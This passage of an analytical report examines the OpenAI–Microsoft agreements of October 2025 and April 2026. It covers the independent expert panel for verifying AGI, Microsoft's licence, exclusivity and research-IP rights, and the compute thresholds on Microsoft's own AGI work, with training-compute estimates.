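On 11 September 2025 the companies announced a non-binding memorandum of understanding. In a joint statement (OpenAI, 2025), they said only that they were working to settle the terms of a definitive agreement and shared a commitment to safety. They did not mention AGI, and Tom's Hardware took the lack of detail as a sign that the main disagreements were unresolved. A non-binding memorandum generally leaves both sides free to walk away, so Microsoft's veto and the old AGI clause stayed in place for another 47 days.

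In the October agreement, each company gave up its main threat. Microsoft agreed to support the restructuring, the first item in the companies' summary. In return, OpenAI could no longer change Microsoft's rights by declaring AGI on its own. The Financial Times had named the size of Microsoft's stake as a sticking point. Microsoft received roughly 27%, down from the 32.5% it held before OpenAI's recent funding rounds diluted its share. The companies have not disclosed how much of its stake Microsoft traded for the change to the AGI clause.

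To restructure, OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent and also had to satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware and California. Delaware's attorney general issued a statement of no objection, and California's, Rob Bonta, told Fortune that his office would not oppose the restructuring in court. Bonta said his office had won concessions to protect charitable assets and to ensure that "safety will be prioritized". Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, said that talks with the two offices had lasted nearly a year.

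### How the panel was to work

The companies described the new procedure in a single sentence: any declaration of AGI by OpenAI would "be verified by an independent expert panel". If the panel agreed, certain rights and payments would change. Microsoft would keep its licence to models and products through 2032 either way, including models made after AGI, so it had far less to lose from a declaration than before.

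Different terms depended on slightly different events. The table quotes the companies' wording for each and gives the outcome that wording would have implied if OpenAI had declared AGI and the panel had disagreed.

| Term | When it changes, in the companies' words | If OpenAI declares AGI and the panel refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive licence, and Azure's exclusive right to host the API | "until Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)" | Probably continue |
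| Microsoft's rights to research IP (OpenAI's confidential development methods) | "until either the expert panel verifies AGI or through 2030" | Continue |
| Revenue share | "until the expert panel verifies AGI" | Continues |
| Compute thresholds on models that Microsoft builds with OpenAI's IP to develop AGI | "prior to AGI being declared" | End, on a literal reading |
| Model and product IP | "through 2032" | Continues |

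The phrase "until AGI" could refer to the declaration, to the panel's decision or to the moment when a system first meets the definition. It most naturally refers to the panel's decision, because a panel that had no effect on exclusivity would have been of little use to Microsoft. The wording on compute thresholds is more puzzling because, taken literally, it would have freed Microsoft from a limit as soon as OpenAI declared AGI, even if the panel then rejected the declaration. The contract may well be more precise than the summary.

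OpenAI could no longer decide alone whether it had reached AGI, but only OpenAI could start the panel's review, because the panel's stated task was to verify a declaration by OpenAI. The companies mention no right for Microsoft to ask the panel whether a model qualified, and no power for the panel to open an inquiry of its own.

TechRadar's *Microsoft says ‘once AGI is declared by OpenAI’ it will be verified* welcomed the panel as an outside check that would bring more transparency and turn AGI into "a formal, technical milestone". It is reasonable to call the panel a check, because directors who must persuade outsiders are less likely to declare AGI for commercial reasons. But the companies did not promise that the panel would publish its findings or even announce that it was meeting, and they released no technical criteria.

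### What the companies left unpublished

The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* noted that the companies had not said who would sit on the panel or what criteria it would use. TechRadar, though enthusiastic, also asked who would choose the members and how they would decide. The companies' summary omits at least six things that a working procedure would need.

- **Appointment.** If each company named one expert and those two chose a third, the third would in practice decide any close case. If OpenAI's board chose all of them, "independent" would mean little. Candidates without a stake in the result might also be scarce, because many leading AI researchers work for OpenAI, Microsoft or a competitor, or hold shares in one.
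- **Size and voting rule.** Three of five experts might agree that a system was AGI when all five would not. A requirement of unanimity would have favoured Microsoft, which benefited from a refusal.
- **Criteria.** The panel might have had only the contract's definition, or a list of tests as well. With the definition alone, it would have had to decide for itself how to measure "most economically valuable work".
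- **Evidence.** A panel that could run the system for weeks on tasks of its own choosing would learn much more than one that read OpenAI's test results. OpenAI might reasonably have resisted giving outsiders that much access to its most valuable and possibly most dangerous model.
- **Deadline.** OpenAI would have owed Microsoft a share of its revenue for as long as the panel deliberated, so slow experts would have benefited Microsoft even if they agreed with OpenAI in the end.
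- **Appeal.** The companies did not mention whether the panel's decision was final, whether OpenAI could challenge it in court, or how soon it could try again with a better model.

A seventh omission is which part of OpenAI would declare AGI. The old terms left the decision to the nonprofit's board, but the October summary refers only to a declaration "by OpenAI", which by then had both a foundation and a public benefit corporation, each with its own board. The foundation controlled the corporation, so the two were unlikely to disagree openly, but the foundation's directors might have been more willing to make a declaration that hurt the business.

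The Decoder's conclusion that "the companies with the most at stake" would be making the decision themselves goes further than the evidence. OpenAI and Microsoft had opposite interests in the result, so each had good reason to object to experts who favoured the other. A panel both accepted might have been quite fair to the two companies. But neither had much reason to choose experts for their concern about the public, which had no part in the agreement.

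Altman and Nadella did little to fill these gaps. The Decoder reported that they gave no shared definition of AGI or timeline for it in a joint podcast after the deal. Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term" in August. That autumn, he and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, set a goal of building a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. They said they would define what that meant rather than try to satisfy everyone with a definition of AGI. In February 2025, Nadella had called it "nonsensical benchmark hacking" for a company to credit itself with an AGI milestone. His objection is a reasonable argument for an outside panel, but the panel would still have needed criteria for judging whether AGI had been reached.

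### How the panel compares with ordinary expert determination

Businesses often let a neutral specialist settle a technical question under a contract, which lawyers call expert determination. When one company buys another, for example, an accountant may decide how much working capital the acquired company had on the day of the sale, and the price rises or falls accordingly. The expert usually has a narrower job than an arbitrator, who can hear a whole legal dispute and decide it much as a judge would.

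Courts tend to uphold an expert's decision if the expert decided the question the contract set. In *Jones v Sherwood Computer Services*, the English Court of Appeal refused to reopen an accountants' decision about a company's sales, because the accountants had done what the contract required and the parties had agreed to accept their judgement, even if it was wrong. On that approach, OpenAI would have had little hope of overturning a refusal to verify AGI merely by showing that other experts disagreed. It would have had to show something like fraud, or that the panel had applied its own test instead of the contract's.

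The wording of the expert's task therefore matters. In *Chicago Bridge & Iron v. Westinghouse* (2017), the buyer of a nuclear construction business wanted an independent auditor to consider claims worth about $2 billion. The Delaware Supreme Court held that the contract gave the auditor a much narrower accounting job, which did not include deciding whether the seller's past accounts had followed accepted principles. The word "verify" is similarly unclear. A panel might verify a declaration by deciding afresh whether the system was AGI, or by checking that OpenAI's tests were sound and its conclusion reasonable. The second check would have been much easier for OpenAI to pass. The companies have not said which they meant, or which country's or state's law governs their agreement.

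The comparison fails because AI researchers have no equivalent of accounting standards for measuring AGI. Two competent accountants looking at the same books will usually reach similar figures. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) states that no generally accepted empirical test for AGI exists. It reviews proposals ranging from the imitation game, in which a machine must pass for a human in conversation, to a list of ten hard tasks drawn up by Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage. A model might pass some of these tests and fail others, and experts would then have to decide which ones mattered. People chosen for their knowledge of AI often have strong views about that already.

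Even a single test can give very different results depending on the software setup. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, when the testers used the same setup for every company's models. It scored 99.9% with a setup that preserved its reasoning between requests. A panel with a pass mark of 90% would have had to choose between the setups, and so between Microsoft and OpenAI. ARC Prize, which runs the test, warns that a near-perfect score does not prove AGI.

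It is also unclear what the panel would have judged. OpenAI said that an internal model more capable than Astra had generated the company's proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and that the company had then used Astra to formalise and check the proof. AGI Society points out that several systems may be able to do together what none of them can do alone. The 2019 contract's definition of AGI refers to "systems", in the plural, so OpenAI could have argued that its models qualified together. Microsoft would presumably have answered that each system had to meet the definition.

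A yes-or-no decision would have made such disagreements matter more. If two accountants differ by 2% over a company's working capital, the price changes slightly. If two members of an AGI panel differed slightly over how much autonomy counts as "highly autonomous", that difference could decide whether Microsoft kept its exclusive licence. Some ordinary contracts also depend on a yes-or-no decision, such as when an independent engineer must certify that a new power station works before the builder is paid in full. But those contracts normally specify the output the station must reach and how long it must run, which leaves little room for disagreement.

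### If the panel refused, or OpenAI stayed silent

Suppose that in early 2026 OpenAI had declared that a new model was AGI. The model outperformed professionals at most office work, but the panel also counted manual jobs and refused to verify the declaration. Microsoft would have gained most from the refusal. It would have kept its share of OpenAI's revenue, its access to research IP and, very probably, its exclusive licence. On a literal reading of the summary, the compute thresholds would also have stopped applying to Microsoft, because OpenAI had declared AGI.

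A rejection by the panel would have hurt OpenAI, though perhaps not for long. OpenAI would have shown its best model to a group of outsiders, and Microsoft would have had a ruling to cite in later disputes. If the contract allowed a second attempt at any time, OpenAI could have returned within months with a stronger model and better evidence. But if it required a two-year wait, declaring AGI too early could have deprived OpenAI of much of the benefit of reaching it before 2030, when Microsoft's rights to research IP were due to end anyway. OpenAI would therefore have had reason to wait until its case was overwhelming, which is presumably what Microsoft wanted from the panel.

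Suppose instead that OpenAI had built a system that clearly met the definition and told no one outside the company. Microsoft would have kept receiving payments from OpenAI and kept its exclusive rights, possibly without knowing that both should have ended. Silence could still have been worth the cost to OpenAI. The compute thresholds would have continued to restrict what Microsoft built with OpenAI's technology, and OpenAI would have avoided outside scrutiny of the system and the government demands that an announcement of AGI would probably bring.

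OpenAI could not safely have hidden the system from Microsoft by staying silent. The companies' definition of research IP includes models meant only for internal use, and Microsoft's rights to research IP continued until the panel verified AGI or until 2030. To end those rights early, OpenAI would have had to reveal the system to the panel. This would have been a hard choice for a director who wanted to keep a dangerous model from both Microsoft and the public, because declaring AGI might have drawn attention to the model.

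The expert panel could have been a credible source of news that OpenAI had built a system able to outperform people at most paid work, but only if OpenAI had declared the system first. The companies created the panel to settle a commercial question between themselves, not to warn the public. Yet the public might care a great deal about such a system, and would have had the most to lose if OpenAI had stayed silent.

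### The February 2026 statement and the absence of a declaration

On 27 February 2026 OpenAI announced new funding and new partners, including Amazon, Microsoft's largest competitor in cloud computing. In a joint statement the same day, OpenAI and Microsoft said that none of this altered their October terms, and that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining whether OpenAI had achieved it remained the same (OpenAI, 2026). They did not reproduce the definition, say whether they had appointed the expert panel or name any of its members.

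The statement is also the best evidence that no panel had verified AGI by then. Microsoft still held its exclusive licence, and the revenue share, which verification would have ended under the October terms, was unchanged. A private declaration by OpenAI that the panel rejected or had not yet considered is harder to rule out, because the companies had not promised to announce one. But no press account of the period reports such a declaration, and the partnership's negotiations leaked so often that it would have been hard to keep secret. Most likely the panel never received a case in the six months between the October agreement and 27 April 2026, when the companies rewrote their terms and made OpenAI's payments independent of its technical progress.

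A serious candidate for AGI appeared less than five months later, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Brockman, by then the company's president, called the release the beginning of "the AGI era" and said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived. AGI Society noted that neither of them named a definition or a test. Under the October terms, Brockman's personal opinion would presumably not have counted as a declaration by OpenAI. But the company would have found it awkward to explain to a panel, or to Microsoft, why its board had not declared AGI when its president believed it had been reached.

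## Which OpenAI technology Microsoft may use, and until when

If the expert panel had verified that OpenAI had reached AGI, Microsoft would have lost some of its rights to OpenAI's technology and kept others. The October 2025 agreement divided the technology into categories, and Microsoft's rights to them end on different dates. The table compares the terms OpenAI and Microsoft published that October with the shorter list OpenAI published on 27 April 2026. Both columns come from the companies' summaries, not the contracts.

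| Technology | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models and products | Licence through 2032, including models made after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails" | Licence through 2032 |
| Research IP: confidential development methods, and models meant only for internal use or research | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | Not mentioned |
| Model architecture, weights, inference code and fine-tuning code | Not research IP; Microsoft "retains" its rights, with no separate end date | Not mentioned |
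| Data centre hardware and software | Not research IP; Microsoft "retains" its rights, with no separate end date | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI's consumer hardware | No rights | Not mentioned |
| Exclusivity | Until AGI | Ended |

Microsoft's rights exclude OpenAI's consumer hardware. If OpenAI sold a pocket-sized assistant, Microsoft would have no right to copy the device, though it would presumably still have a licence to the model it used.

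### Research IP and the parts of a model

The companies define research IP as "the confidential methods used in the development of models and systems". They exclude four things that a company needs to use a finished model: the weights; the architecture, or design of the network, such as how many layers it has and how they connect; the inference code, which runs the model; and the fine-tuning code, which trains it further for a particular job. With all four and enough chips, Microsoft can run an OpenAI model on its own servers and adapt it to work in Excel.

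Microsoft would still struggle to build the next model as well as OpenAI could. It would want to know how OpenAI chooses its training data, what behaviour OpenAI rewards during training, and which expensive experiments failed. The companies do not list these examples, but "confidential methods" most naturally describes this kind of knowledge.

When its research rights ended, Microsoft could therefore go on using the models it already had. It could not easily give up the methods it had learned, and OpenAI would struggle to prove that a Microsoft engineer was still using an idea from 2029. Microsoft would mainly lose access to new methods. If OpenAI found a much cheaper way to train models in 2031, Microsoft would have no right to know how it worked.

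The October summary is least clear about models that OpenAI does not plan to release. The companies wrote that research IP includes "models intended for internal deployment or research only". The next sentence begins "Beyond that" and lists what research IP does not include, starting with architecture and weights. But a model consists largely of its architecture and weights, so the summary seems to both include these models in research IP and exclude them from it.

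The answer depends on what "beyond that" means. If it means "apart from those internal models", the list of exclusions applies only to other models. An internal model, including its weights, would then be research IP, and Microsoft's rights to it would expire by the end of 2030. If it means "in addition", the exclusions apply to every model. Microsoft would then keep its rights to the internal model's weights, probably through 2032, and classifying the model as research IP would have almost no effect.

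"Apart from those internal models" is the better interpretation, because it gives both sentences a purpose. Courts generally avoid interpretations that make a contract term pointless. Still, the companies wrote this passage for a blog post, and the contract may define each category precisely.

The companies say that Microsoft "retains these non-Research IP rights" but not for how long, so the end date for the excluded items must also be partly inferred. Weights and architecture are parts of a model, so the 2032 date for models presumably applies to them. The end date for OpenAI's data centre designs is less clear, because they are neither models nor, in the ordinary sense, products.

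Some press summaries have confused these categories. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's Microsoft contract negotiation is a necessary step toward a future IPO* reported that Microsoft would have "under-the-hood access" to OpenAI's models until 2030 or AGI. Most readers would take that to mean access to the weights and architecture. Under the published terms, however, that deadline applies to the methods OpenAI used to make a released model, and Microsoft keeps the weights for longer. The description is accurate only for models that OpenAI keeps for itself.

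Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft had kept access to OpenAI's technology through 2032, which is correct for models and products but at least two years too long for research IP. Microsoft's licence to models ran through 2032 whatever the independent panel decided, so Microsoft didn't need the panel's approval to use an AGI model. Fortune's statement that the access included "any AGI models verified by an independent panel" could suggest otherwise.

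### "With appropriate safety guardrails"

The phrase about guardrails is the only licence term in either summary that refers to safety. It comes directly after the companies' statement that Microsoft's rights now include models made after AGI, so it probably applies only to those models, though the grammar also allows it to apply to everything Microsoft licenses.

The companies have not said what a guardrail is. Suppose OpenAI built a model that qualified as AGI and could also give expert help to someone making a biological weapon. The contract might require Microsoft to keep using a filter that blocks dangerous questions, to keep the weights in a few high-security data centres, or to wait until the model had passed certain tests before putting it into a product. The filter would be a small burden on Microsoft, while a testing requirement could delay its products by months.

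It is also unclear who would decide which guardrails were appropriate. In a contract, "appropriate" usually implies some standard of reasonableness, so neither company could expect to win a dispute just by insisting on its own view. But reasonable engineers disagree about how much testing a powerful model needs, and a judge would have few established standards to apply. The contract may include a procedure for such disputes. If it does not, the companies would have to work out a difficult question when they had the least time to do so.

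### Having a licence, having the only one, and having AGI in it

Whether Microsoft has a licence, whether OpenAI may grant the same rights to others, and whether the licence covers AGI are separate matters, though accounts of the partnership often treat them as one. Until October 2025 Microsoft's licence excluded AGI. The October agreement extended the licence to models made after AGI but made it exclusive only until AGI. If the panel had verified AGI in June 2027, OpenAI could then have licensed its models to Amazon or Google, but Microsoft would have kept its own licence, including to the AGI model, for more than five years afterwards.

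OpenAI could still use its own technology and sell ChatGPT, but exclusivity restricted what it could give to others. That restriction helps explain some of the permissions in the October summary. One allowed OpenAI to release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, if they met "requisite capability criteria" that the companies did not publish. Without permission, releasing such a model would have given everyone technology that OpenAI had promised to license only to Microsoft.

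The rule that kept OpenAI's API on Azure had exceptions. OpenAI could offer the API to US national security customers on any cloud. It could also develop some products jointly with other companies, but any that had an API had to run on Azure.

The joint summary gives no date on which exclusivity would end if AGI never arrived. Microsoft told investors on its October 2025 earnings call that its exclusive IP rights would continue "until AGI or through 2030", and gave the 2032 date for model and product IP. It must have meant whichever came first, because exclusivity could otherwise have outlasted AGI, which would contradict the joint summary. Microsoft would therefore have had no exclusivity in the last two years of its licence, even without AGI.

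When the deal was announced, Microsoft's licence had a little over seven years to run, and its exclusivity could have lasted little more than five. It lasted 181 days, until the companies made the licence non-exclusive on 27 April 2026. Milanesi (2025) was therefore wrong to write in *Microsoft Redefines Scale*, the day after the announcement, that Microsoft had secured "decades-long exclusivity rights".

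OpenAI had already begun working with Microsoft's competitors by then. *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026) notes that Amazon's cloud business had become the only outside cloud company allowed to distribute OpenAI Frontier, a platform for managing teams of AI agents. Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the deal but did not sue. They may have disagreed about whether Frontier counted as an API product, which the October terms would have kept on Azure. OpenAI can now sell all its products through any cloud, so the question no longer matters.

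Under the October terms, OpenAI had promised not to grant anyone else the rights that Microsoft held. The April agreement allows it to do so, though the April summary does not mention any company that has received such a licence. Foley writes that the agreement seems to give Microsoft's official approval to what was already happening. That fairly describes the cloud terms, but the licence change goes further, because distributing an OpenAI product does not necessarily give Amazon the right to modify the model or build it into its own product.

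Microsoft kept a smaller advantage, which is that OpenAI's products will "ship first on Azure" unless Microsoft "cannot and chooses not to" support what they need. Foley paraphrases this exception as Microsoft being "unable or unwilling", but the published wording requires both. Read literally, Microsoft would keep its priority even if it could support a product and chose not to. That odd result is probably due to loose drafting. The companies do not say how long OpenAI must wait before offering a product elsewhere.

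The April agreement ended Microsoft's exclusivity, as a verified declaration of AGI would have. OpenAI became free to license its models to others without a panel first verifying that it had achieved AGI.

### What happened to research IP after April 2026

In the April summary, the companies say that Microsoft "will continue to have a license" to OpenAI's models and products until the end of 2032. The word "continue" suggests that this is the October licence without its exclusivity, so it probably still covers AGI, though the companies do not say so directly. They also do not mention research IP, the safety guardrails or the 2030 limit on research rights. In the April summary, 2030 is instead the year when OpenAI's revenue-share payments end.

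Microsoft's research rights may have continued unchanged. The companies call the new deal an "amended agreement", and an amendment normally leaves in force the terms it doesn't change. If they did continue, Microsoft would still lose its research rights two years early if the panel verified AGI in 2028.

The companies may instead have kept the 2030 date and removed the reference to AGI. They said they wanted to simplify the partnership, and keeping an expert panel for one category of IP would be odd. A third possibility is that Microsoft gave up its research rights altogether, since the companies now mention only models and products. This is the least likely of the three, because Microsoft would have surrendered more than four years of access to OpenAI's methods, and OpenAI would have had good reason to announce that.

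Foley concludes from the new payment terms that the "until AGI" clause has gone. This is certainly true for exclusivity, because Microsoft has no exclusivity left to lose. It is only probable for research IP, where a much weaker form of the clause could survive without making either company's statements false. The requirement for guardrails may have survived in the same way. Dropping it would be stranger than dropping the AGI clause, because Microsoft's licence still seems to cover the models the requirement was written for.

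Microsoft's regulatory filings do not settle the matter. In October 2025, Microsoft (2025) gave the US securities regulator a copy of the joint blog post, not the contract. It "furnished" the post, which carries less legal liability than formally filing it, though Microsoft's lawyers still had good reason to check the wording before it went to investors.

Three months after the amendment, Microsoft published its annual report for the year to June 2026. The report's business overview describes Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's intellectual property as "including models and infrastructure, for integration into our products". It gives no end date for those rights and does not mention research methods or guardrails.

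The annual report uses the word "infrastructure", which does not appear in the April list of licensed IP. The word could refer to the data centre hardware and software that the October summary put outside research IP. If so, Microsoft kept at least some rights beyond "models and products". This is weak evidence, though, because Microsoft had described its rights in almost the same words in January 2025 and may simply have reused them in the annual report.

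Elsewhere in the report, Microsoft says it believes that its research and product development "are not materially dependent on any single license". This is surprising, because Microsoft built much of its AI business on OpenAI's models. The belief may help explain why the OpenAI contract is not among the exhibits, since US rules require a company to file a licence if its business materially depends on it. Microsoft also warns investors that changes in its access to other companies' technologies could make its AI less competitive. The two statements are compatible, because losing a supplier can hurt a business that does not depend on it.

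If OpenAI makes public the confidential S-1 that Wehner reported on, the missing terms are more likely to appear there than in Microsoft's quarterly reports, which mainly update its financial results.

On its earnings call two days after the April amendment, Microsoft told investors that it was "innovating on OpenAI IP" to evaluate its products and lower their costs. As examples, it said that Copilot could now retrieve information in several steps, and that an assistant called Researcher had become faster and more accurate by adjusting its reasoning to the complexity of a request. An ordinary API customer could do some of this, but the phrase suggests that Microsoft does more than send questions to a model and receive answers. It might be using the weights and fine-tuning code that it holds as part of its model rights. The examples are also consistent with the use of confidential methods,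 which would mean that its research rights had survived.

### One model from 2027 to 2033

The table covers a hypothetical model that OpenAI trains in 2027, uses only internally for a year, releases in 2028 and replaces in 2033. It assumes that the October 2025 terms still apply except where the companies have announced a change, and that no panel verifies AGI.

| Date | Microsoft's position | Basis |
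|---|---|---|
| 2027: training | May use OpenAI's training methods | Interpretation: assumes that research rights survived April 2026 |
| 2027–28: internal use | Has rights to the model | Interpretation: the category depends on OpenAI's intentions |
| 2028: release | Has a non-exclusive licence to the model | Published wording |
| End of 2030 | Loses its rights to the training methods and keeps the model | Interpretation: assumes that research rights survived April 2026 |
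| End of 2032 | Its licence to the model ends | Published wording, but the effect on copies already in use is interpretation |
| 2033: successor | Has no rights to the new model | Published wording, if OpenAI also finishes the model in 2033 |

The year of internal use is the hardest to classify. Research IP includes models "intended" only for internal deployment or research, so a model's category depends on OpenAI's plans. If OpenAI always meant to release the model, it was an ordinary model from the start, even before customers could use it. If OpenAI built it to speed up its own research and decided a year later to sell it, it began as research IP and changed category. OpenAI's internal emails might be the best evidence of what OpenAI intended.

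In 2027, the model's category would make little difference, because Microsoft would have rights to it either way. The category would matter a great deal if Microsoft had given up its research rights in April 2026, or if the model dated from 2031, after those rights had expired. Microsoft could also have rights to a model without having a copy of it, and neither summary specifies when OpenAI must hand over the weights.

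If the 2027 model turned out to be AGI, little in the table would change. Microsoft's licence to the model would still run through 2032, and Microsoft would have no exclusivity to lose. Any guardrail requirement that survived the April amendment would begin to apply. Microsoft might lose its research rights before 2030, but only if the panel still existed and verified OpenAI's declaration.

The phrase "through 2032" most naturally means that Microsoft must stop using the model on 31 December 2032. Some software licences let a customer keep the versions it already has after its right to new ones ends. If Microsoft's licence worked that way, Copilot could keep running the 2028 model indefinitely. The October wording counts against this, because the companies extended Microsoft's "IP rights" through 2032, not just its right to receive new models.

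By 2033 the model would be five years old and probably far behind the best available, but replacing it could still be expensive. A bank that had spent a year testing a Microsoft product built on it might have to repeat the tests with a different model. Microsoft might also have trained its own version of the model for the bank's work. That version would contain OpenAI's weights, altered by Microsoft's training, and the companies have not said whether Microsoft could keep using it.

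The successor falls outside the licence if OpenAI both trains and releases it in 2033. If OpenAI finished the model in November 2032 and planned to release it in January, Microsoft could argue that it had a licence for the last few weeks of the year. That would be too little time to launch a product, and Microsoft would need a new contract to use the model afterwards.

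## Limits on Microsoft building AGI itself

OpenAI's weights and confidential methods gave Microsoft much of what it needed to build a competitor to OpenAI, but the contract reportedly prevented it from trying until October 2025. The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030* attributes this to unnamed sources who spoke to the Wall Street Journal. Mustafa Suleyman later confirmed the bar to Business Insider, saying it had limited Microsoft to smaller models and to adapting OpenAI's models, according to TelecomLive's *Microsoft AI CEO Mustafa Suleyman*.

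*Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports that the contract also capped the computation Microsoft could use to train a model. Suleyman called the cap "a big limitation" for a company of Microsoft's size. The companies have not published the figure, and it is unclear which version of the contract introduced either limit.

The cap made the bar easier to enforce, because it is easier to determine whether a training run exceeds a number than whether a team improving a coding assistant is also doing AGI research. Microsoft could still train a sizeable language model. In August 2025, while the bar applied, it announced MAI-1-preview, which was trained on about 15,000 Nvidia H100 chips, according to Microsoft AI's *Hill-climbing MAI models for GitHub Copilot and Excel*. The cap was probably not Microsoft's only problem, since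 The Information reported that Suleyman had trouble replicating OpenAI's models.

OpenAI probably wanted the bar because, without it, Microsoft could have taken the last model OpenAI built before AGI, added its own research and computing power, and perhaps reached AGI a year later. The AGI clause would then have given OpenAI only a year's lead. The bar also helped OpenAI commercially by stopping its largest supplier from using OpenAI's methods to compete with it. Both the bar and Microsoft's access to OpenAI's technology were due to end in 2030, which suggests that Microsoft accepted the bar in exchange for the access.

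### The October 2025 thresholds

The October 2025 agreement ended the ban on Microsoft building AGI itself. OpenAI and Microsoft announced that Microsoft could now "independently pursue AGI alone or in partnership with third parties". But if Microsoft used OpenAI's IP to develop AGI before anyone had declared AGI, its models would be "subject to compute thresholds", which the companies described as "significantly larger than the size of systems used to train leading models today".

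Goldman and Kahn describe the earlier cap as covering any model Microsoft trained. The new thresholds cover only models that use OpenAI's IP, so Microsoft can train a model of any size from its own research.

What counts as using OpenAI's IP is less clear. Starting from OpenAI's weights plainly counts, and so does following one of its confidential training methods. Distillation (training one model on the outputs of another) very likely counts too. A harder case is a Microsoft engineer who spent two years adapting OpenAI's models and then joined a team building a new one, because the engineer may copy nothing and still know which experiments to skip.

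The companies also did not explain what happens when Microsoft reaches a threshold. Microsoft might have to stop, or it might only have to notify OpenAI or ask for its consent. The plural "thresholds" suggests there are several, perhaps one for each stage of training or each year.

### How to measure training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations a developer performs to train a model, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Goldman and Kahn explain the earlier cap in terms of calculations per second, but that measures a computer's speed. A company could get around a limit on speed by training for longer, since a cluster half the size can do the same amount of training in twice the time. The October phrase "size of systems used to train" could refer to either total compute or speed.

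For a language model, a common estimate of the total is

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

where parameters are the model's weights and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. The six comes from about two operations per parameter to process each token and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula then counts only the active ones.

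According to Lockwood's *MAI-1*, Microsoft trained MAI-Base-1 on 8,192 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. The model has 35 billion active parameters and was trained on 30 trillion tokens, so its pre-training took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

If the largest training runs of October 2025 used 10²⁶ operations and the unpublished threshold is ten times higher, at 10²⁷, MAI-Base-1 used less than 1% of what the threshold allowed. If each of its 8,192 chips sustained 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, Microsoft would have needed almost four years to reach 10²⁷. A threshold of this size would not have affected Microsoft's early models, even if the company had built them with OpenAI's IP.

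That would change as training runs grew. Microsoft AI's *Microsoft Build 2026* (2026) puts past growth in frontier training compute at a trillion-fold over 15 years, or about 6.3-fold a year. In *Building a hill-climbing machine*, Suleyman (2026) expects another thousand-fold increase in three years, or tenfold a year. In the keynote on the same day, Microsoft gave a less specific timeframe for that increase, "in the next few years". If the increase took five years, growth would be about fourfold a year. The table shows how many months after October 2025 a leading training run would reach the threshold at each rate.

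| Growth in leading training runs | Threshold 10 times the October 2025 level | 30 times | 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold a year | 20 months | 30 months | 40 months |
| 6.3-fold a year | 15 months | 22 months | 30 months |
| 10-fold a year | 12 months | 18 months | 24 months |

Even the slowest case ends in early 2029, well before Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models expires. A fixed threshold that looked generous in 2025 could therefore become a serious restriction while the licence is still in force, unless the contract raises it over time.

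Better training methods loosen the limit, because they let a developer build a more capable model with the same computation. The AI company Magic reports an extreme case in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), where it matched a leading model from the Chinese lab DeepSeek with about a fiftieth of the computation. If Microsoft became only four times more efficient, it could train a model under the 10²⁷ limit that would previously have needed 4 × 10²⁷ operations. Its competitors could use similar methods without the limit, so Microsoft would still fall behind them. The limit would protect OpenAI's commercial position reasonably well, but it would be a poor way to keep Microsoft from building a dangerous system.

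If Microsoft starts with an OpenAI model that took 10²⁶ operations to train, the contract might count those operations toward the threshold, or only the ones Microsoft adds. If the threshold is only slightly above the largest existing training runs, including OpenAI's operations could leave Microsoft without room for a major training run of its own.

### What Microsoft has built since

Nine days after the October agreement, Microsoft announced a superintelligence team under Suleyman. He told Goldman and Kahn that Microsoft now had "a best-of-both environment" because it could pursue its own superintelligence and still work closely with OpenAI, but he expected the company to take several years to get fully onto that path. By August 2026, Ali Farhadi was leading the team. *Microsoft 2.5* (Foley, 2026) reports that he described its long-term mission as self-sufficiency.

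In June 2026 Microsoft announced seven of its own models for text, code, images and speech. The main one, MAI-Thinking-1, is a medium-sized reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before it answers. Microsoft AI (2026) reports that it trained the model from scratch, without distilling other companies' models. Suleyman goes further and writes that his team built every component itself, "from architecture to training pipeline to post-training". If that is accurate, the thresholds did not apply to MAI-Thinking-1 at any size. Microsoft had other reasons to say this, since business customers want to know where a model's training data came from, but the claim would also help it in a dispute with OpenAI.

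In October 2026 Suleyman told employees that Microsoft's next large model, MAI-Base-2, outperformed the base model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and had taken a quarter of the computation to train. A base model is the result of the first and usually most expensive stage of training, before the developer teaches it to follow instructions. The comparison drew on technical information Microsoft holds about OpenAI's models, according to *微软AI负责人：自研模型MAI-Base-2性能超OpenAI同类，算力仅其四分之一* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 that relays Business Insider's reporting. Testing a finished model against OpenAI's probably doesn't count as using OpenAI's IP to develop AGI. OpenAI would have a better argument that it does if Microsoft used the results to decide how to train the next model.

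Suleyman was more modest in public. In November he said the model was "in the same ballpark" as the one behind GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *Microsoft Puts Its Own AI on OpenAI's Scoreboard* (Faisal, 2026). It scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better and OpenAI's newest models score below 0.8. OpenAI had also released GPT-6 Astra by then, so Microsoft had come close to a recent OpenAI model but not to OpenAI's best.

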